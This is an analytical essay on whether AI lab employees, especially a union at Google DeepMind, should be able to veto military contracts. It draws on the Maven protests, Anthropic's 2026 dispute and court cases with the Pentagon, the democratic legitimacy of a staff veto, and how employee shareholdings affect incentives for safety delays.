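In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, for which Google supplied software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". That June a senior executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

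The staff had won, but the Pentagon continued the programme without Google. According to Lovely, Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, took over the work. The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and study intelligence. Years later, the Pentagon began using Claude on classified networks through Maven.

Google's staff had much less success in April 2024. Protesters occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, some of whom said they had only been watching, and kept the contract.

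By February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing several labs to drop their limits on how it could use their models. In "We Will Not Be Divided", a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, Google and OpenAI staff warned that the Pentagon was counting on each company's fear that the other would give in. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February.

In April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work. That failed too, and Google signed its "any lawful purpose" deal the same month. According to Lovely, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection have also agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for any lawful purpose.

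Measured against the total headcount of Google's parent company, about one employee in 20 signed the Maven petition in 2018, but only about one in 300 signed the April letter. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. The 2024 dismissals had also shown that employees could lose their jobs for protesting.

The contracts were different too. Maven was a separate project, reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, so the company could drop it without affecting its main products. The 2026 deal covers Gemini itself, and refusing it could have shut Google out of a large and growing market. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff pressure had always worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. That is much easier with a small contract. The Pentagon also let Google leave in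 2018 without punishing it, but by April 2026 every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

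In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

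In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to make it supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally applied the label and ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

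The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

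A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law defines the risk more broadly. The majority read it to cover any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny the customer some function, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers could use its product.

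The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bars contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

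Anthropic risked losing far more than one contract. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled business. A lab that refused the same terms because of a union veto would run the same risk. On the majority's reading, the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons, so a union veto would be no defence.

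### What the Pentagon lost

A military that loses a supplier could also lose some capability, time or quality. Anthropic's departure seems to have made a fair amount of work for the Pentagon but caused few other problems.

The Pentagon kept using Claude while it looked for replacements. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October, about a month after the 180-day deadline, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja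 de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Korean journalist 정 (2026) attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

The changeover took about seven months, but the Pentagon had a working model throughout. It might have kept one even after an abrupt withdrawal, because Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had installed it. A lab that withdraws can hold back its future models, but the customer's loss grows as the old model ages, so a military that finds a new supplier within a few months loses little.

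It is less clear whether quality suffered. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he is an unreliable source because he wrote the memorandum justifying the label. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government computers, but blamed the difference on the government's platform, which lacked agents and a connection to email. Neither remark is a real comparison of the models on military tasks.

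Anthropic did have one product that the government was reluctant to give up. In April it announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos that month, although the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a risk. Lovely thinks Mythos made the government more dependent on Anthropic than ever. A refusal seems to matter most when no competitor can match the product, and competitors usually catch up before long.

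Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms also failed to preserve its contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accept any lawful use. Accepting the terms would have removed the bans too, so Anthropic's decision affected who supplied the model much more than what the Pentagon could do with it.

It may also have made the next refusal less effective. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it now uses several. If DeepMind's staff won a veto and used it, the Pentagon would lose a supplier it had already prepared to do without.

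### Why several labs would matter more

A veto's effect depends on which other labs are still selling. In a hypothetical example, a military can buy from three labs. Lab A's best model is three months ahead of Lab B's, which is three months ahead of Lab C's. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's permission, is ten months behind Lab A's.

| Who withdraws | Best model left | Months behind the leader |
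|---|---|---|
| B alone | A's | 0 |
| A alone | B's | 3 |
| A and B | C's | 6 |
| A, B and C | The open-weight model | 10 |

Lab B's veto achieves nothing on its own, but if Lab A has already withdrawn, it sets the military back another three months. The staff of a lab that isn't in the lead therefore have little to gain from a veto unless they expect other labs to withdraw too. Even if all three labs withdrew, the military would have a model about as good as the best one from ten months earlier. Two of the companies on Lovely's list, Nvidia and Reflection, develop open-weight models, and a developer that changed its mind could not take back copies the Pentagon had already downloaded.

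Getting several labs to refuse together is hard because each withdrawal makes the remaining contracts more valuable to whoever stays. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to prevent this, but it covered only two labs and did not bind the management of either. At least five other companies now have similar deals.

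Unions would have to win the same clause at each lab separately because of the law on bargaining and sympathy strikes. They might try to reassure the first lab with a clause that took effect only after its competitors had signed one too. In the United States, that could break antitrust law, which generally bars competing companies from agreeing to boycott a customer. Unions have an exemption for ordinary bargaining, but the Supreme Court held in *Pennington* (1965) that a union can lose it by agreeing with one group of employers on terms to impose on others. A union could safely make the same demand at every lab, but linking the agreements would be much riskier.

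The government would also respond. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A joint refusal would give the labs some protection, because the Pentagon could hardly exclude every leading model at once. But the Pentagon would then have more reason to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened. No court has decided whether that law can force a lab to drop limits on how a customer uses its model.

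### What staff could see

A veto over whole contracts needs little monitoring, since staff can read a proposed contract and vote on it. But if staff banned only the use of AI for weapons or surveillance, somebody would have to check that the customer kept to those limits.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company could neither see the military's prompts nor enforce the limits technically. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. When an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Amodei said Anthropic had no objection to that use.

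A union representative would know even less than the managers. DeepMind employees with security clearances might see more, but they could be prosecuted for telling their union.

An "any lawful purpose" contract leaves very little to check, because it rules out only illegal uses and the customer's own lawyers are the first to decide what is legal. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon can legally buy data about Americans, including their movements, and use AI to build profiles of them. Amodei wrote that late in the negotiations the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Similarly, no American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

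A lab could enforce a limit without seeing any prompts by training its model to refuse certain tasks, and staff could test the model before delivery. But this might be the surest way to lose the government as a customer. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. The majority saw Anthropic's control over how each new version behaves as part of the risk.

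Staff can more easily monitor what happens inside the company. They know whether a manager has asked them to adapt a model for choosing targets, and union representatives could inspect the contracts if their agreement allowed it. A clause that banned custom work on targeting would be fairly easy to enforce, though it wouldn't stop a military from using the ordinary version for targeting. A ban on military contracts would also have to cover resale, because Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. Otherwise, Google could honour the ban while a contractor supplied Gemini to the same users.

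### Worse tools, precedent and delay

Defenders of the Pentagon's position think a successful veto could do harm. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know it will do the job.

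If a union veto kept a better model from the military, soldiers and civilians could die because the worse one missed an incoming attack or mistook a family's car for a military vehicle. Rival states would gain if their labs faced no such veto. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika made a broader version of this argument when Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

This is a serious argument against banning all military work or withdrawing without notice. It is much weaker against a narrow limit on something the model does badly. Amodei said he refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably. If he was right, agreeing would have given soldiers a dangerous weapon. The limit was also in the contract from the start, so no commander had reason to plan on that use.

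A veto is unlikely to be both futile and dangerous to soldiers. If a rival can replace the lab within months with an equally good model, soldiers lose almost nothing. They would lose a good deal if several leading labs withdrew together, which is also the only case in which a veto would keep much AI out of weapons. Supporters of a joint veto therefore have to accept that it would probably leave their own country's forces with worse tools, including for uses they consider legitimate, unless they limited it to particular weapons.

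Lovely answers the futility objection by arguing that examples and precedents have immense power. Some evidence supports this. Google's pledge after Maven lasted almost seven years, and Anthropic's stand led employees of Google and OpenAI to file a court brief supporting a competitor. But their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway, and managers elsewhere were probably influenced more by the label than by the principle. That could change if the full court overturns the label on rehearing, because the next lab to refuse would then risk losing a contract but much less of its other business.

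Delay also has some value if people use the extra time. In a few months, legislators might restrict the buying of bulk data, or engineers might find out how often a model misidentifies a target. Anthropic's refusal caused very little delay, because Claude kept running until its replacements were ready. A union would probably gain more time by refusing to help build something new that competitors couldn't yet build, such as a targeting system that needed the lab's own researchers.

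## Do unelected staff have the right to block government work?

Suppose a lab's researchers held up a new targeting system by refusing to help build it. They would be obstructing something an elected government wanted, though no voter had chosen them. Several prominent people in government and the defence industry think that is wrong in principle, however good the researchers' reasons.

### The case against a staff veto

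In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Emil Michael said it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies to the ones Congress had passed. Congress writes the bills, the president signs them and agencies make the rules, he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Pete Hegseth also told Dario Amodei in person that he would not let any company set the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

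People who sell to the military agree. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, said that defence companies that go beyond what the law requires in choosing their customers want a "corporatocracy", in which executives control American foreign policy (Fortune, 2026). *Who Decides*, by Frederico, reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, thinks the core issue is who decides, and that elected leaders should. The America First Policy Institute holds that only people accountable to the American public should have power over military technology.

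They were all talking about companies and their executives, but the objection is at least as strong against a union. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If all 1,200 of DeepMind's London staff voted in a ballot, 601 of them could stop a contract that the winner of that election wanted. DeepMind hired these people for their skill in machine learning. They are well paid, they live in one expensive city, and most of them probably can't vote in American elections. An American who dislikes what Congress does with AI can vote against her representative, but she has no say in a ballot of DeepMind's staff. Staff voting in secret don't have to give reasons for their decisions, as judges do, or face an opposition, as legislators do.

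### Refusing to work is not governing

The simplest reply is that an engineer who declines to work on targeting doesn't rule anybody. She makes no laws and gives no orders, and the Pentagon can still do everything it could before, but without her help. Democratic governments rarely claim a right to anyone's labour outside conscription and emergencies. The reply is stronger when the customer is a foreign government. If the engineer lives in London, American voters have no authority over her choice of work, and Parliament has not required her to work for the US Department of Defense.

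Luckey's version of the objection goes too far. If a company had to sell to whomever the government chose, every civilian manufacturer that turned down a defence contract would be undermining democracy. Michael made the narrower complaint that a company can't sell AI to the military and then forbid military uses. According to Semafor, the Pentagon's view is that the buyer decides how to use a model, as with any other weapon. This complaint is reasonable when a sale has conditions attached, but it does not apply to a lab that declines to sell or an engineer who declines a task.

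The reply works well for an individual right to refuse, but much less well for a collective veto. Suppose a clause lets the company sign a military contract only if a majority of the bargaining unit approves. Of 1,200 staff, 590 vote for a contract, 200 vote against it and 410 don't vote. The contract fails because it needed 601 votes. The 590 people who were willing to do the work can't do it at Google, and neither can their colleagues in California, who help to build Gemini but had no vote. The 200 opponents have withheld their own labour and also decided what other people may do with theirs.

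Supporters of a veto can answer that the company agreed to the clause. Firms often promise lenders or investors that they will stay out of certain businesses, and nobody thinks those promises usurp the government's power. This is a good answer to the charge that the union has usurped public power, since in law the company has declined to sell, but it doesn't help the staff who lost the vote.

If enough researchers used a right to refuse, they could stop a project as surely as a veto would. But each would decide only about her own work and could change her mind, and the lab could hire someone willing to replace her.

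### Executives are unelected too

The people who make these decisions now are also unelected. Two founders control about half the votes at Google's parent company, and Anthropic's seven founders can vote as a majority bloc. Steinhorn suggests that a union of researchers could curb this concentration of power by moving some of it outside management.

The critics also apply their principle unevenly, because they object when unelected executives refuse to sell to the government but not when they agree to. Google's leaders deleted the company's weapons pledge and later put Gemini on classified networks, and the public didn't vote on either decision.

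This reply shows that the present arrangement isn't democratic, but it doesn't give staff a mandate. If a lab's staff gained a veto, the government would have to satisfy two unelected groups instead of one. Executives could still refuse any contract, and staff could refuse some of those that executives accepted. A staff veto would therefore only add refusals, which is an improvement only to people who already think labs sell to armed forces too readily. The argument better supports giving staff seats on an oversight panel, where they would share a decision that executives now make alone.

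### What an elected government can still do

A union at one lab could hardly dictate defence policy, since the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months. But if staff at every leading lab used a veto together, they would come close to setting that policy.

A union veto can block a government purchase, but elected governments can also legislate, and a union contract could not override a law. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reports that some experts doubt the Defense Production Act could force a lab to drop its limits, but Congress can pass a clearer law.

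Michael blurs this distinction when he appeals to what Congress has passed. The demand that labs accept every lawful use came from Hegseth, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed by a tie-breaking vote. Elected politicians disagree about the demand. Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Hegseth during the dispute that decisions to use deadly force must remain with humans.

Voters have little control over individual military contracts, but they can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget. The Pentagon has favoured a type of agreement that avoids much of the usual red tape, and an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that it is also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Weak oversight of military purchases is a much stronger reason for Congress to oversee them better than for Google's staff to take over the job.

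### When a lawful order is wrong

An elected government can ask for something terrible without breaking the law. Viehoff writes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that states have "authority gaps", meaning that some of the laws they make and enforce are not morally binding. If people sometimes have no duty to obey a law, they can hardly have a general duty to help with a government contract.

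In 1974, engineers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines from the Chilean air force, which had bombed the presidential palace during the previous year's coup. The engines stayed at the factory for about four years. The contract was lawful, and an elected British government was in office. Few people today would say the engineers wronged British voters.

Workers have used the same power for very different ends. In 1917 Britain's seamen's union stopped labour delegates from travelling to a peace conference in Stockholm because it opposed any talks with Germans during the war. The delegates represented far more workers than the union did. Anyone who wants staff to have a veto should accept that people like the seamen could use it as well as people like the engineers.

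Moral disagreement of this kind is a reason to let individual staff refuse work rather than give staff a collective veto. An engineer deserves protection from taking part in a war even if she is wrong about it, and the lab can ask someone else to do the work. If a majority of staff hold a veto and are wrong, they might keep air defence software from a country under attack.

### What theories of work imply for a lab

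Much of the philosophical case for giving workers power starts from the power employers have over them. In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, Anderson (2015) argues that most American workplaces are private governments, where managers can give orders and punish disobedience, and where they treat their reasons as none of the workers' business. She does not think the freedom to quit solves this, pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

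Anderson considers four ways to protect people from any government: the right to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice in decisions. At a lab, these would support advance notice of military assignments, a right to refuse them, an end to DeepMind's lifetime ban on disparaging the company, and some staff role in management. She doesn't commit to a model for that role, but she calls Germany's system of employee representation highly successful.

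Her argument fits lab researchers imperfectly. She worries about the roughly 80% of workers who have little say over the terms of their jobs, and she sets aside the few stars who can dictate their own contracts. Some of the most sought-after researchers are close to having that power. She also thinks workers who run their own firms find it hard to agree, because people with different skills have different interests. A lab would have this problem if its scarce researchers were in the same bargaining unit as hundreds of replaceable engineers.

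A more important limit comes from Anderson's principle that a government should answer to the people it governs. Google's managers govern an engineer's working day, so the engineer should have a say in it. But a Pentagon contract also affects people outside Google, including soldiers, taxpayers and people living under the drones, and the principle gives staff no special claim to decide for them.

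The political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends strikes in stronger terms. In *The Right to Strike* (2018), he describes the right as a right to resist oppression, which can justify coercive tactics such as mass pickets even when they break the law. Tribune's *The Only Effective Strike Is a Disruptive Strike* (2023) gives the reasoning, which is that most people have to work for somebody else, under managers with wide powers, and strikers are demanding control over parts of their own lives.

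Gourevitch is thinking mainly of warehouse and fast-food workers, who often need pickets to win because employers can replace them easily. Skilled workers who are hard to replace can win by staying at home, as he says of the Verizon technicians who struck for seven weeks in 2016. DeepMind's researchers resemble the technicians, so they would hardly need his defence of coercion. They are also less oppressed than the people he wrote it for. He treats harm to third parties as a separate problem, and most of the dispute over a weapons veto is about third parties.

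Umbers's justification for unions in *Workplace Domination and Labor Unions* may suit a lab better. He argues that industrial action protects workers from domination by their employers, and that workers need unions because individuals struggle to organise it alone. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may be afraid to decline a military task, even if she is well paid. On this view, she has a strong claim to a union and to its help in winning a right to refuse.

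Critics of workplace democracy argue that being affected by a decision doesn't give workers a right to vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote on it. By the same reasoning, Google's staff have no right to choose its customers. But Nozick's view is also a problem for the Pentagon, because it leaves Google's owners free to refuse any government's business or to sign a clause that gives staff a veto.

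Critics of political strikes also worry that they distort democracy. In *The Limits of Collective Bargaining in Public Employment* (1969), the law professors Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter made this argument about strikes by public employees, which they said give one interest group a weapon that its opponents lack. Teachers can shut down the schools to demand higher pay, for example, but parents who want lower taxes can't. The Evatt Foundation defends strikes on ideological grounds as a form of political participation by citizens. It cites a broad definition of political strikes, which includes both attempts to depose a government and attempts only to influence its policy.

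The strongest objection to using a strike to change defence policy seems to be that it gives some citizens more political influence than others. A nurse who opposes autonomous weapons can vote, march and write to her representative, while a Gemini researcher who opposes them can also strike to withhold the model from the military. Defenders of political strikes can reply that companies also have extra influence, through lobbying and money, but that is a reason to reduce companies' influence as well.

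Compact's *The Weapons of the Weak* takes the middle position that people should strike only in emergencies, after elections and other remedies have failed, which it says happens often. By that standard, staff might be justified in striking to keep a lab from helping to automate killing without oversight if legislators had ignored the danger, but they would not be justified in striking over a defence ministry's use of Gemini to write letters.

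### How democratic is a union?

According to the organisers, DeepMind's management at first tried to discourage staff by claiming that unions are undemocratic. Steinhorn thinks this argument failed because unions exist to negotiate on behalf of as many people as are involved. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since someone can negotiate for a thousand people even if most of them didn't choose her.

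Turnout is one weakness, because a union can win recognition with the votes of a minority of the bargaining unit. The rules for British strike ballots can produce stranger results. Saunders (2022), in *Why Strike Ballots are Undemocratic*, compares two university branches that voted on a strike over pensions in 2021.

| | Newcastle | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Members entitled to vote | 1,250 | 731 |
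| Votes cast | 619 | 370 |
| Votes for a strike | 496 | 228 |
| Support among all members | 39.7% | 31.2% |
| Lawful mandate to strike | No | Yes |

Newcastle had more support by every measure but fell just short of 50% turnout. Seven more votes would have given the branch its mandate, even if all seven had been against the strike. Opponents can therefore do better by not voting than by voting no, but only if they guess the turnout correctly. An engineer at DeepMind who opposed a research strike would face the same choice, and the result might not show what the staff wanted. Saunders blames the law for this, and Parliament imposed the turnout rule against unions' wishes.

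The veto clause in the earlier example has the opposite bias. Almost three times as many people voted for the contract as against it, but it failed because too many people didn't vote. It would have passed if the clause had counted only the votes cast. Both sides would need to agree on how to treat abstentions before signing a veto clause, because that rule could decide more contracts than the arguments for or against them.

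Majority rule is also harder on the minority when the vote is about a matter of conscience. Most people can live with a pay scale they voted against. But an engineer whose parents live under bombardment may feel as strongly that she should work on air defence as her colleague feels that he should not. Both could follow their consciences if each had a right to refuse, but a veto allows this only for the side that wins the vote.

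DeepMind's staff would have less influence over the national union than over a local ballot. British law requires unions to elect their leaders at least every five years, but most of the Communication Workers Union's members work in post and telecoms, so the lab's staff would have very little influence over who led it.

Management is in a poor position to complain about a union's internal democracy, because without a union every decision stays with managers whom the staff can't remove. Even a union with mediocre turnout is a more democratic way to run a workplace. But that doesn't give it a democratic mandate on defence policy, because even a unanimous vote on full turnout would include only Google's employees.

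### Are staff closer to public opinion than their employers?

Some supporters might say that staff speak for the public better than executives do. The public is worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think development is too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A union that demanded more testing before each release would probably be popular.

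It is much less clear whether staff share these worries more than their employers do. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter who had talked to employees at major labs thought the employees cared less about safety than their managers did. Another expected the reverse, reasoning that companies keep much of the gain from a powerful model while everyone shares the risk, so ordinary workers, at least those without stock options, should want more caution. Both views are guesses. Both executives and staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which suggests that the two groups aren't neatly divided on how fast to develop AI.

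The polls are even weaker evidence of what the public thinks about military work. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want their country's army to have the best model. AP-NORC also surveyed Americans, while the DeepMind staff work in Britain and object partly to sales to Israel. It isn't clear which country's public they would need to agree with.

Staff would not gain democratic authority even if the public fully agreed with them. Suppose a poll found that 64% of Americans supported a ban on selling AI for autonomous weapons, and a union used its veto to impose one. If the public changed its mind the next year, the union would keep its veto, and voters could do nothing about it. Officials have democratic authority, even when they do something unpopular, because the public can choose and remove them. If sharing the majority's opinion were enough, a chief executive who shared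 it would have as good a claim as the union. Staff can still take a favourable poll to legislators, who have the authority to act.

### How much justification each power needs

An individual right to refuse needs the least democratic justification, because it gives the engineer control only over her own work. Defenders of workers' self-government have long held that a group should manage the affairs that concern its members far more than they concern anyone else. That principle covers an engineer's assignments but not an army's weapons.

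A union's right to information needs somewhat more justification, because a union that reads a draft military contract may learn things that voters don't know and that the government has good reason to keep secret. For ordinary safety tests, the main secrets belong to the company, and the public often has a stronger interest in disclosure.

An oversight panel that only publishes its opinions adds to public debate and takes no power from elected officials. A panel that can stop a military contract needs more legitimacy than it gets from having its members chosen by staff and managers. Including members appointed by a legislature would provide some of that legitimacy.

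A collective veto over military contracts needs the most legitimacy, and better union voting rules could not provide it. The best case is for a narrow veto that covers specified weapons, requires published reasons and gives way to any statute. Legislators could then overrule the staff openly, and voters could judge the legislators for doing so.

Safety demands usually need less justification than military ones. A lab that rushes out a model before testing is finished is normally not following the orders of an elected government. Staff who delayed the release would be overruling executives, who would otherwise have exposed the public to a risk it had not voted on. Michael's complaint about policies that go beyond what Congress has passed is too broad here, because it would also rule out every voluntary safety commitment, including those that labs made at governments' request. A short delay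 also leaves elected governments free to decide, since legislators can still allow the release a month later, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

The difference narrows when the government wants the model for itself. A staff veto over a cyberdefence model such as Anthropic's Mythos would be a decision about national security, even if the union called it a safety measure. Long delays can also harm people outside the lab, such as patients waiting for a treatment the model might help find, and they have no vote in the union either. Staff would need almost as much justification to block a model indefinitely as to veto weapons work, but little more than a good technical reason to demand four more weeks of testing.

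## Do staff shareholdings favour racing?

A union would press for a four-week delay for testing only if its members wanted one. Many lab staff own shares in their employer, and if the delay lowered the value of those shares, they might prefer to launch sooner. A democratic union could then press management to go faster.

### How labs pay staff in shares

A lab usually offers a new researcher a salary and a grant of equity. The equity may be options, which let her buy shares later at a price fixed now, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares at no cost to her. Either kind typically vests, or becomes hers, in instalments over about four years, so she loses about half if she leaves halfway through.

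An employee of a private lab can sell the shares she has earned only when the company arranges or permits a sale to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. By March 2026, OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Some Anthropic staff also sold shares privately before their company listed, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports.

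A stock market listing gives a company's shares a daily public price and lets staff sell them without asking the company to find a buyer, though usually not all at once. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026), and the company's filings set later dates for reselling other restricted shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026).

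Anthropic's employees have options and stock units worth about $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), which used the holdings listed in the prospectus. That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The prospectus does not show how the equity is divided, and people who joined early probably hold far more than the rest. Press estimates put most of the workforce above $1 million (IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026)), which is a better guide to a typical employee's holding than the average. About $85 billion of the total is in stock units that staff have not yet earned.

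DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was worth roughly $4 trillion in early 2026 and earns most of its money from advertising. Delaying a Gemini model would therefore affect their wealth less than delaying a Claude model would affect the wealth of Anthropic's staff. Alphabet's shareholders also have a hedge, because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If Anthropic won customers because Gemini was late, Alphabet's shareholders would recover about 13 cents of every dollar Anthropic gained in value.

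### What a delay would cost a member

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its growth, and that its duties to the public may lower the value of its shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). The company has also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An employee with shares could therefore lose money if her lab is careful, but in the worst case a careless lab could cause a catastrophe that kills her.

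Suppose an engineer has $3 million of unvested shares, and a safety delay would cut their value by 10%, or $300,000. If she values her own survival at $10 million, the delay is worth it to her only if it lowers her chance of being killed by AI by at least 3 percentage points ($300,000 ÷ $10 million), for example from 10% to 7%.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The figures below are invented, apart from the company values of $1.6 trillion and $4 trillion.

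| Situation | Shares | Fall in value | Her loss | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | $3 million | 10% | $300,000 | 3 points |
| A recent recruit with a small grant | $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 0.5 points |
| An early employee | $20 million | 10% | $2 million | 20 points |
| She values her two children's lives as highly as her own | $3 million | 10% | $300,000 | 1 point |
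| Every lab delays together | $3 million | 2% | $60,000 | 0.6 points |
| A delay costs Alphabet $160 billion, as much as 10% of Anthropic | $3 million | 4% | $120,000 | 1.2 points |
| A $1.6 trillion lab gives up a contract worth $150 million in profit | $3 million | 0.01% | About $280 | 0.003 points |

The last row suggests that equity gives staff little reason to defend military contracts. Even someone with $3 million at stake would lose less than the price of a good dinner for four. Government retaliation against the whole company, like the Pentagon's against Anthropic, could cost them much more, but a $5 billion loss to the company would reduce their holding by only about $9,000. Equity matters mainly for decisions that could put the lab out of the race.

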